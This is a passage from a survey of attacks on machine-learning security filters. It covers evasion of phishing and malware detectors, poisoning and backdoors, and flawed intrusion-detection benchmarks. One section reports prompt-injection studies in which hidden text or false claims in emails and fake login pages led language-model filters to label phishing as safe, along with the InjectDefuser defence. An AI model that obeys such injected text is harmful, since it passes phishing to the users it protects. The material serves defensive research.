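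The researchers first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since companies rarely report them and may not recognise them. The researchers then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a commercial product in daily use. The detector analyses screenshots of the web pages that phishing emails link to, not the emails themselves.

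The detector combines several image classifiers that recognise features such as logos and login forms. It passes pages it is unsure about to a human analyst. In July 2022 these included 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The others they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

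These are the most common tricks on the 100 pages, some of which used more than one:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Several of these are old ways to stop software from reading text in images. An attacker can do all of them with basic image-editing software, without computing a gradient.

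However, the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, which favours the paper's conclusion. Biggio and colleagues' attack aims for the lowest possible score, so the detector would confidently classify a phishing page that used it successfully as harmless, and no analyst would see it. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common among pages that partly fooled the detector, but not what was on the pages that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that nobody can tell from a finished page how its author made it. In their slides, they answer the question in the title with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

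The paper's main argument, which doesn't depend on this sample, is that attackers want money or access and choose the cheapest method of getting it. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in an online discussion that the paper reproduces. He said the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trait for defenders to recognise, rather than calculating an evasive input. In the funding campaign, for example, the invisible character was easy to add but gave defenders an excellent trait to search for.

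Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting its queries to the detector, and the winners made only 320, while the fourth team made 9,982. But the winners were two specialists who submitted their last pages on day 42, while the fourth team had probably automated most of its work. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their effort, but query counts still leave out most of the human effort. The contestants could also see how the detectors scored their pages, which real phishers rarely can.

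### When cheap tricks stop working

Battista Biggio, one of the developers of the gradient attack, replied to Berlin that defences against calculated attacks are still useful because they make attacks harder. An attacker who can get past a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to do anything harder, but that could change when the filter improves.

With some invented figures, suppose a spammer sends a million messages and earns 5 cents for each one that gets through. If c is the cost of preparing the attack and p the share that gets through, the profit is:

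1,000,000 × $0.05 × p − c

| Attack | Cost | Share through | Profit | Share through after the filter improves | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | $100 | 50% | $24,900 | 1% | $400 |
| Calculated from a surrogate | $10,000 | 60% | $20,000 | 60% | $20,000 |

At first the calculated attack gets more mail through but earns the spammer less. Once the filter removes invisible characters, the calculated attack becomes a much better choice. This assumes that removing those characters does nothing against calculated attacks and that the spammer has no third option, such as hijacking the accounts of trusted senders. Either assumption may be wrong, so the reply describes only what could happen.

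The best evidence that attackers can evade a deployed email filter comes from researchers who attacked Gmail with Google's permission. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) explain that it is impractical for Gmail to run every malware scanner on every attachment. A neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type, so Gmail can send PDFs to a PDF scanner and programs to a program scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the wrong scanner examines it, and the attacker doesn't need to fool the PDF scanner.

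Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers knew every weight. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. The researchers used gradients to find which of those bytes affected the output most, then changed only nonessential ones, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify files 90% of the time across seven common file types, and the files still worked.

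The 90% is the success rate against Magika, not the share of malware that Gmail would deliver. The researchers reported one example of the complete attack. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed and altered it so that both Magika and older file-type checks would misidentify it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise seemed to send it to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts. A recipient's computer might not open a file without that extension, though a common version of Linux did.

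So for this part of Gmail, calculating the change was easier than building malware that could fool a specialised scanner. But these attackers were researchers, several of them at Google, and nobody has documented criminals doing the same. For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues as finding no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients.

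Google has since changed the version of Magika that Gmail uses. Retraining the same architecture from a different random starting point would have helped a little. With ten changed bytes, an attack planned on one such copy fooled another only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the real weights. But an attacker could recover most of the difference by training several copies and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore developed the stronger defence that Gmail now uses. Even a well-equipped attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time.

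### Telling attackers less

Mail services can make evasion harder in several ways, even without a perfect classifier. The simplest is to tell senders as little as possible. Bursztein advises operators to keep feedback minimal, delay it, and never return detailed error codes or confidence values. Proofpoint accidentally broke the last of these rules through its email headers.

Even if a filter sends no notice when it blocks a message, a spammer can find out by sending the message to a test account. For malicious attachments, some underground services test a file against all the antivirus products, and others disguise it, sometimes with a guarantee.

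Operators also limit how often anyone can test a filter by capping the number of actions from one account or network address, or by asking frequent users to solve a puzzle that is hard for software. Lowd and Meek needed 61,982 test messages to find the best good words against their naive Bayes filter. With a limit of 100 messages a day, one account would need about 620 days to send that many.

It would also take 620 accounts one day. Bursztein says the widespread use of such limits is a major reason for the black market in accounts and network addresses, which spammers can also use for other purposes, such as reporting their own spam as "not spam". A limit on probing therefore makes it more expensive, and deters an attacker if the accounts cost more than the extra delivered mail is worth.

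### Combining detectors that fail differently

Bursztein's third recommendation is to combine detectors of different kinds. In 2018 Gmail used a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and some methods he did not reveal. A spammer who finds words that get a message past the linear classifier still has to evade the reputation system.

Combining detectors helps more when they make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss 10% of spam, only 0.1% gets past all three when their errors are independent, but 10% does when they all miss the same messages. Combining detectors can also increase false positives. If each one wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate mail and any one of them can block a message, the filter may block up to 0.3% of legitimate mail. That is one reason to add up the detectors' scores, as Rspamd does, instead of letting any single detector block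 a message.

The attackers behind the funding campaign tried to weaken several layers of filtering at once. They used the invisible character against checks on wording, the many domains against sender blocklists, and the marketing platform against checks on the reputation of the sending machines and links. If Microsoft's figure is right, most of the messages still didn't get through.

Facebook's defences against spam on its social network have four layers, according to an insider account by Apruzzese and colleagues. The first looks for automated activity, which stops many attackers who would test thousands of variants. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth judges the content itself, and the attacks in most research papers target this layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.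 Facebook may also vary its response by removing the post, banning the account, requiring the user to solve a puzzle or waiting before it acts. An attacker would struggle to train a useful surrogate model from such confusing feedback.

But layers only help if they get to examine the message. In Gmail, Magika's identification of a file's type determined which specialised scanner saw it, so one mistake could let a file bypass a scanner that would have caught it. A better PDF scanner would not have fixed this, because the disguised PDF would never have reached it.

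### Reading the message as a picture

Microsoft's filter can also render a message as an image of what the recipient would see and read the words with optical character recognition (OCR). The invisible character doesn't show in the image, so OCR reads "funding" as one unbroken word. The same method should defeat the old Gmail trick, provided the filter's image leaves out the same parts of the message as the recipient's mail program. It takes more computing than reading the text directly, which matters for a service that handles billions of messages.

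It also revives the older contest over text in images. The blurred and stretched logos in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample show that phishers were still trying to defeat OCR in 2022, with some success against a commercial detector. Microsoft analyses the text in both the message and the picture. To hide "funding" from both analyses, a spammer has to disguise the word in the source and make it hard to read on the screen, where the recipient may notice something is wrong.

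## Language models as writers of phishing and as filters, from 2023

In 2003 Graham thought spammers could beat his filter only by rewriting each message in less spammy language, and that no software short of AI could do that for them. By 2023 such software was cheap and easy to use. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. It can write or judge text by following instructions in ordinary language. Attackers can use one to reword phishing emails, and defenders can use one to read them.

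### Rewording at almost no cost

Phishing emails often contained spelling mistakes and odd phrases, which helped older filters detect them. A campaign also usually sent everybody the same text, so one reported copy helped a filter recognise the rest. A language model writes correct, businesslike English and can produce a different version for every recipient. Rewording doesn't disguise the links or the sending machine, so it mainly affects checks on the text.

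There is less evidence than one might expect of how much this hurts older filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a study in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and some classical classifiers. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). In one, spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. In the other, phishing written by three chatbots evaded detection in over 70% of tests. Neither figure separates the effect of better wording from the effect of mail being unfamiliar to the filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues' test of messages written by GPT-3.5 had the same problem.

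Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of rewording better, but the filters they tested were language models. They took 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all recognised, and had GPT-4o rephrase each one in professional language without changing what it asked for. After they discarded refusals and corrupted text, 189 emails remained. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 of these (12.7%), GPT-4o missed eight (4.2%) and Grok-3 missed none. The models probably still caught most of the emails because the rewording left the requests, such as those for a password, in place.

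Low miss rates are less reassuring when each new version takes almost no effort to write. If every version had an independent 4.2% chance of passing, an attacker who wrote 20 versions would have a 58% chance that at least one passed. At 12.7%, the chance would be 93%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since some requests are too blatant for any wording to hide. The attacker also needs a test account to learn which version worked.

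Smaller detectors can also detect machine-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector, trained only on classic phishing and harmless mail, that got an F1 score of 91% on 333 machine-written emails tailored to their recipients. The F1 score combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flagged emails that are phishing. Attackers also make mistakes. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes a real message that still began with the language model's introductory remark. But legitimate senders use language models too, so recognising machine writing isn't enough to identify phishing.

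### Spelling correction against two kinds of phishing

Kulal and colleagues tested whether cleaning up an email's text helps a conventional classifier detect machine-written phishing and phishing with altered spelling. Their basic clean-up removes capitals, punctuation, numbers and very common words. The full version also corrects spelling and splits joined words, so "settlment" becomes "settlement" and "travelagency" becomes "travel agency".

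Kulal and colleagues trained classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and on internal mail from the company Enron from 1997 to mid-2001, then tested them on later mail. To create altered phishing emails, they ran four automated attacks on 498 emails. Each attack inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters until the classifier accepts the email or the attack fails. They then cleaned the emails that had evaded the classifier and classified them again.

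The table shows the results for a neural network. The first two columns of figures are as published and cover only the emails that had got past it. The last two are calculated from the published counts and cover all 498 emails, assuming that those the network had already blocked stay blocked after cleaning.

| Attack | Evasive emails caught, basic clean-up | Evasive emails caught, full clean-up | All emails caught, basic clean-up | All emails caught, full clean-up |
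|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 18% | 89% | 40% | 78% |
| Kulal and colleagues' own | 22% | 89% | 49% | 79% |
| TextBugger | 42% | 63% | 60% | 57% |
| Pruthi | 7% | 53% | 87% | 83% |

Over all the emails, full clean-up helped a lot against two attacks and did slight harm against the others, although the published figures suggest that it helps against every attack. This is because the network trained on corrected text was easier to fool before cleaning. TextBugger fooled it with 408 emails, compared with 277 for the network trained on text with only the basic clean-up.

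The attacks also didn't account for the spelling corrector. An attacker who has a copy of it could search for changes that survive correction. With full clean-up, the network caught 93% of unaltered phishing instead of 90%, but the published results imply that its false positive rate rose from 3.6% to 5.5%.

Kulal and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 for about 300 phishing emails but kept only 88, because many weren't convincing, partly due to the models' safeguards. Full clean-up improved detection of these emails for nine of the 15 combinations of classifier and text features and worsened it for six. The neural network in the table went from 98% to 100%, while a classifier that compares each email with its nearest neighbours fell from 93% to 47%. The mixed results are unsurprising, because language models make few spelling mistakes for the software to correct.

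Even the 100% score is weak evidence, because this test contained no legitimate mail and a filter that flagged everything would have scored the same. All the legitimate training mail came from one company more than 20 years ago, so the classifiers may have flagged some of the new emails only because they looked modern.

### A filter that reads for meaning

To use a language model as a filter, an operator writes instructions (the prompt), adds the email and asks for a label. The operator does not have to supply a collection of labelled mail. The model can recognise a polite note about an account review as an attempt to obtain a password, even if the note shares few words with earlier phishing.

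Hasan and colleagues tested language models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails. GPT-4o labelled 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. They then used a sample in which only one email in ten was phishing. With a short prompt, GPT-4o caught all the phishing, but 24% of the emails it flagged were safe. With a longer prompt that listed five warning signs, that share rose to 42% and GPT-4o also missed some phishing.

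The wording of the operator's instructions affects a language model's error rate, much as a threshold does in an older filter. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that language models handling email on their own failed at rates above 97% under the worst instructions, which the researchers had optimised to cause failures.

Hasan and colleagues also measured false positives on 170 legitimate emails, in English and in machine translations into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Here are those results beside the ones for reworded phishing:

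| Model | Reworded phishing missed | Legitimate English mail flagged | Legitimate translated mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Grok-3 caught all the reworded phishing but also flagged many legitimate emails. A person who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose about 12 of them to a filter with Grok-3's error rate, and about one with Claude Sonnet 4's. The translated emails may be harder to judge than mail by native speakers, because machine translation can introduce odd phrasing. Still, an international company couldn't use a filter that flags a quarter of legitimate mail in some languages.

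### Instructions inside the message

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the email as one stretch of text. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but the models have no strict internal boundary between text to obey and text to judge. A sender can therefore try prompt injection, which means including text meant for the model, such as a claim that its task has changed or that a security team has already approved the message. In a good-word attack, by contrast, the spammer only adds evidence that the message is harmless.

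Hasan and colleagues added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. Grok-3 then labelled 12.3% of them safe, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. The models would have missed some of these emails anyway, but the study doesn't report how many, so the instruction may have had very little effect.

A second test suggests that injection can backfire. The researchers added six kinds of instruction to the 189 reworded emails. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the emails without an injected instruction, but only 2.9% of the versions with one. GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, while Grok-3's rose from zero to 1.6%. A likely explanation is that honest senders have no reason to tell a filter what to conclude, so the instruction itself looks suspicious. Hasan and colleagues mention attack success rates of 10% to 40% in their conclusion, but no attack in their rewording and injection tests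 succeeded more than 12.7% of the time.

### Two thousand fake login pages

Prompt injection worked much better in *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), which tested how well models detect phishing websites. The researchers built login pages that imitated ten well-known brands. They wrote 25 injection messages and tried each one in eight places on each brand's page, which made 2,000 pages. Some of the places were invisible to visitors, such as comments in the page's code, and others held tiny or faint text. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and the web address.

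All four models correctly identified every phishing page when it contained no injection. The researchers counted an attack as successful if, with an injection added, the model gave any answer other than "phishing", including a refusal or a reply in the wrong format. They compared a short prompt, a detailed prompt from earlier work and their own defence, InjectDefuser. They also measured false positives on 250 ordinary websites.

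| Model | Attacks succeed, short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | Ordinary sites flagged, short prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The most effective messages claimed, rather than ordered: they said that the page was harmless, for example because a university used it for security training. With the short prompt, such claims worked 58% of the time on GPT-5 and 97% on Grok 4 Fast. The model can't check such a claim from the page alone.

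InjectDefuser encloses the page between markers that an attacker can't predict and tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence, never as instructions. It can also look up the brand's real web addresses, so the model doesn't have to rely on its memory or the page's claims. Finally, it checks that the model's reply has the required format, repairs small errors and treats serious ones as a possible sign of tampering.

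The defence worked very well with GPT-5, where only five of the 2,000 attacks succeeded. It worked much less well with Llama 4 Maverick, and it made Gemma 3 flag a quarter of ordinary websites. On 225 altered copies of real phishing sites, 8.9% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded even with the defence, so the artificial pages may have been too easy, though the mix of attacks was also different. Koide and colleagues tried only simple injections not adapted to InjectDefuser, and an attacker who knew about it might do better. But all four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

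Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they treat replies from which they couldn't extract a label. Hasan and colleagues left them out, while Koide and colleagues counted them as successful attacks. The second choice makes sense for an automatic system that lets a site through when it gets no usable answer. If an operator instead sent those cases to an analyst, the attack would waste the analyst's time without getting the site past the detector.

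Messages in parts of the code that visitors never see generally worked better than visible ones. Showing the model only the screenshot would remove the hidden text, but models with better vision capabilities are also better at reading faint text that a visitor would overlook.

### What email companies have seen

Most reports of real attacks on language-model filters come from companies that sell email security. They have an interest in making the threat look serious and their products look effective.

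Sublime Security is one of these vendors. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott describe two phishing emails that Sublime found in 2026. One contained the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter in zero-size letters. The other contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's filter caught both. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but said he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen different cases in one week.

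Bertiger and Wescott call this hidden text indirect prompt injection, though it gives the model no instructions. It is a good-word attack that uses whole stories instead of lists of words. Messages that openly tell a model to ignore its instructions made up less than 1% of the prompt injection Sublime saw.

Hidden padding is common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), from another vendor, reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text between April and July. That figure counts detections and doesn't show how many emails reached an inbox. The padding may not have been meant for language models, since it could also lower the spam score from a word-counting filter. Similarly, the senders described in Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) used characters known for hiding instructions to language models, but only to split up sales words.

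Cisco Talos, also a vendor's research group, showed in *Too salty to handle* that a small amount of hidden text changed GPT-4o mini's reading of a phishing email's intent from "neutral" to "positive". The test used a single email and a small model that received the raw code. Talos recommends removing hidden text before any detector reads the message. A filter can't block every email that contains hidden text, because legitimate senders also hide content, for instance to provide separate layouts for phones and computers.

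The clearest report of an injection aimed at a filter came in June 2026. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) describe phishing emails with a block of text far below the visible message, written as if an AI system were describing its own work. They think the attacker wanted a scanner to treat this text as its own reasoning and miss the phishing. Sublime, where both work, flagged the emails. Scholten and Filar also suggest that part of the text might have been a tracking code or a marker for other phishing software, so the attacker's purpose isn't certain.

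In October 2026 Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted AI assistants rather than spam filters. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), instructions hidden in the email could make an assistant present it as genuine or urgent when summarising the recipient's inbox. To get past the filter first, the email relied on older methods, including a trusted sending domain and a password-protected attachment. Barracuda didn't say how common the campaign was.

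Koide and colleagues searched real phishing websites for prompt injections aimed at language-model detectors and found no clear examples. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers use the easiest method that works.

### Harder to fool with words, but slow and suspicious

Language-model filters seem harder to evade by rewording. Nine good words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter, while a complete rewrite got at most about one phishing email in eight past the models that Hasan and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the mail and the false positive rates were different. A fair test would run the same reworded emails through an older filter and a language model, with both set to the same false positive rate, but none of these studies did that.

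However, instructions injected into the input can change a language model's verdict, which is impossible with a filter that only adds up weights. The risk depends heavily on the model. On the real phishing sites, injections succeeded against the defended GPT-5 about 9% of the time, compared with 20% to 48% for the other three models. An operator who picks a smaller model to save money may therefore get one that is easier to manipulate. If many filters use the same base model, an injection that works on one may also work on the rest.

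Speed and cost are also obstacles. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 took an average of 14.65 seconds per website. A mail service that spent that long on each of a million messages a day would have to process about 170 at once, around the clock. The extra text in InjectDefuser's prompt alone would cost about $720 a day at the price Koide and colleagues give. Checking an email without a screenshot should be faster and cheaper, but still far slower than adding up word weights.

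Operators can save time by sending the language model only the messages that faster filters cannot classify confidently. But then a phishing email that those filters confidently classify as harmless never reaches the model, just as a disguised PDF never reached Gmail's PDF scanner. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* instead uses distillation, training a small network to imitate a larger one. A small classifier not trained to follow instructions should be immune to prompt injection in the strict sense, though padding might still cause it to misclassify emails.

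False positives are probably the biggest problem for now. The best model in Hasan and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate English mail, while Graham's filter wrongly flagged about 0.06% in 2003, though only on one person's mail. At that error rate, a language model shouldn't block mail on its own. Wescott advises treating it as one layer among several. In a filter that adds up points, as Rspamd does, the operator can cap how many points the model's verdict adds or removes. A successful prompt injection then can't change the score by more than that amount, and the checks on the sender and links still count.

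## Weaknesses that arrive through data, models and updates

An evasion attack disguises malicious input without changing the detector. An attacker who can influence the detector's training data may not need a clever disguise later. A developer's mistake can weaken a detector just as badly.

### Poisoning a filter with a dictionary

Because a spam filter learns from the mail it receives, anyone can add to its training data by sending mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, one of the two filters that Wittel and Wu had tested. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trains on the attacker's emails with the correct label, spam.

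Each attack email contains an entire English dictionary. Once the filter is retrained on these emails, it treats every word in them as stronger evidence of spam, including the words in the organisation's own mail. Adding a word to the attack never makes a legitimate message look less like spam, so the ideal attack email contains every word the recipients might use.

A few such emails are enough. Suppose the filter from the pills example has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and then learns 20 dictionary emails as spam, about 1% of the total.

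| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Weight | Weight after 20 dictionary emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 50 | 200 | −1.39 | −1.07 |
| meeting | 10 | 100 | −2.30 | −1.22 |
| auditor | 1 | 10 | −2.30 | 0.72 |
| gasket | 1 | 5 | −1.61 | 1.42 |

"Thanks" and "meeting" still count as signs of legitimate mail, but the rarer words become signs of spam because 20 extra appearances far outnumber the few the filter had seen before. Many of the names and work terms that Graham relied on to identify legitimate mail are this rare.

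In one experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. Attack emails containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than those containing a 98,568-word dictionary, because the Usenet list included slang and common misspellings.

The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because dictionary emails are enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. An administrator who looked at message sizes would notice them.

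Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack that needs fewer words. A company that wants to stop a rival's bid from arriving could send the customer spam full of words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival's products. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough. The attack leaves most other mail alone, so the filter's overall error rate might not reveal it.

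Neither attack gets spam past a filter that stays on. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker could teach the filter to let spam through if it learned the attacker's emails as legitimate.

### False reports to Gmail

Spammers have tried this on Gmail, whose users can report that a message isn't spam. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

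This is good evidence that criminals try to poison a working filter, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Bursztein didn't say how many false reports there were or whether the filter got worse. His count also covers only attempts that Google noticed, and large bursts of reports are the easiest to notice.

According to Bursztein, attackers also misuse reports in the other direction, flagging legitimate content as abusive to damage a competitor or take revenge. The aim is the same as in the attack on a rival's bid, but flagging takes much less preparation.

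### Harmless files with a hidden mark

Developers of malware detectors need far more examples than their customers supply, so they often get them from threat feeds that accept files from anyone. An attacker can submit files to these feeds but can't choose the labels, because the feed usually labels each file by running it through several antivirus programs. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a malware classifier without choosing the labels.

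In one attack, the attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values. Antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to treat the combination as a sign of harmless software. The attacker later gives malware the same combination. This weakness is called a backdoor, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it because the detector still works normally on files without the combination.

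The main experiment used a public collection of Windows programs with 600,000 training samples. The researchers marked 6,000 of them, or 1%, by changing eight of their 2,351 features. One of the two detectors they tested then caught less than 3% of the marked malware, all of which it would have caught before. Its false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

That attacker knew the detector and could change any feature. Changing many of the features would break a program, so the researchers built a tool that altered only 17 features. When the attacker also had to plan the mark on a surrogate model, the two detectors still caught about 55% and 57% of the marked malware. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and chose a mark that blended in with ordinary software, marking 1% of the data reduced detection by about 11 percentage points, and marking 4% reduced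 it by about 40.

Even 1% may be hard to achieve. Severi and colleagues say that commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of samples, so an attacker would have to get at least 100,000 marked files into the training data. A script could submit that many, but so many files with a common trait might attract attention. The experiment covered only malware. A filter or intrusion detector that learns from submitted emails or traffic is open to the same attack, though the numbers could be quite different.

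### Benchmarks that teach the wrong lesson

A developer can introduce a similar weakness by accident. Much research on intrusion detectors relies on a few datasets of traffic staged in test networks. One of the most popular is CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of simulated office traffic and attacks. A program called CICFlowMeter converted the packets into about 80 features for each connection.

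In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the original packets and found that CICFlowMeter ended its record of a connection too early. A connection closes only after both sides have signalled that they have finished sending, but CICFlowMeter stopped at the first signal and recorded the last few packets as a new connection. These extra connections made up 25.9% of the dataset, and each had the same label as the connection it came from.

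The labels were also flawed, because the dataset's creators marked all traffic between an attacker's address and a victim's address during a certain period as an attack, whether or not anything harmful happened. In the botnet recordings, infected computers tried to contact the machine that controlled them, and it rejected two out of three attempts. A classifier trained on this data learned to recognise rejected connections instead of botnet traffic. It caught only 45% of the connections labelled as botnet traffic, but its accuracy over the whole dataset was 99% because botnet traffic made up so little of the total.

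After Engelen and colleagues repaired the program and relabelled the empty connections, the classifier caught 99% of the botnet traffic. Overall accuracy was still 99%, so anyone who looked only at that number would have missed both the problem and the repair. The new detection rate doesn't prove that the classifier had learned to distinguish botnet traffic, because one of its important clues was the absence of a rejection, which many harmless connections share.

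In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many more errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and released corrected data. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further flaws in the labels and packet capture. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) also lists duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps.

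*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the repaired CICFlowMeter lacks the standard time limit after which real network equipment closes the record of a long connection and starts a new one. A detector trained on the tool's output could therefore receive different numbers for the same connection once it is in service.

### Shortcuts in the recordings themselves

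If all the attacks in a dataset look alike, correcting its labels won't fix that. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) reports questionable design choices in all seven of the popular datasets it examined. In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the same web page, so 97% of the server's replies were within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No harmless connection had a reply of that size. A simple classifier with three features did as well on this data as a neural network designed for the task, but neither result shows how well the classifier or the network would detect an attack on another page.

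The time of day can also reveal attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because each one took place within a short period. CADE, a system for recognising unfamiliar kinds of attack, had used the time of each connection as a feature. When Flood and colleagues removed it, CADE's F1 score on one unfamiliar attack, infiltration, fell from 0.9999 to 0.05. On a corrected version of the dataset, the score was 0.996 even without the time, so wrong labels partly explain the drop. But in the same test, CADE scored zero on password guessing.

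Shortcuts also distort research on evasion. In another dataset, UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the limit on how many routers may forward a packet are alone enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, although neither has much to do with the attacks. Flood and colleagues changed these features to match harmless traffic and evaded every model they tried. A published gradient attack had succeeded every time against the model it was calculated for, but only 79% of the time against other neural networks and 17% against a decision tree.

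A real attacker could easily set the router limit, as Ptacek and Newsham did, but switching protocols would stop many attacks from working. The comparison mainly shows that UNSW-NB15 is a poor test of evasion methods. NetDiffuser's figures came from the same dataset, so they may partly reflect the same shortcuts.

Few researchers seem to have checked for such problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, and found only a handful that examined the recorded packets.

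### What a detector makes of an attack it has never seen

Leaving out a whole kind of attack can test whether a detector has learned more than the details of its training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used the corrected CIC-IDS2017 dataset to train four detectors on five families of attack, such as port scans and password guessing, and test them on a sixth, leaving out each family in turn. For comparison, Zaro trained them on all six families and attacked them by altering up to 42 features, typically by no more than a factor of about two. All the detectors had a false positive rate of about 1%.

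| Detector | Known attacks caught | Known attacks caught after the most effective alteration | Unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The detectors' apparent robustness to altered versions of known attacks was a poor guide to how well they caught new ones. Random forest and XGBoost were equally hard to fool with altered features, but XGBoost caught only about half as much unseen attack traffic as random forest did. XGBoost missed 90% of port scans and 96% of password guessing when it had not trained on them.

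Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic caught just 11% and 5% of the attacks on average. Harmless traffic includes so many oddities that most attacks were not among the strangest 1%.

The averages also hide how much results varied by chance. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one of five runs and none in the other four, depending on which samples it trained on. Each test had only 221 botnet connections, but random forest's results on the much larger set of port scans also varied widely, from 23% to 85%.

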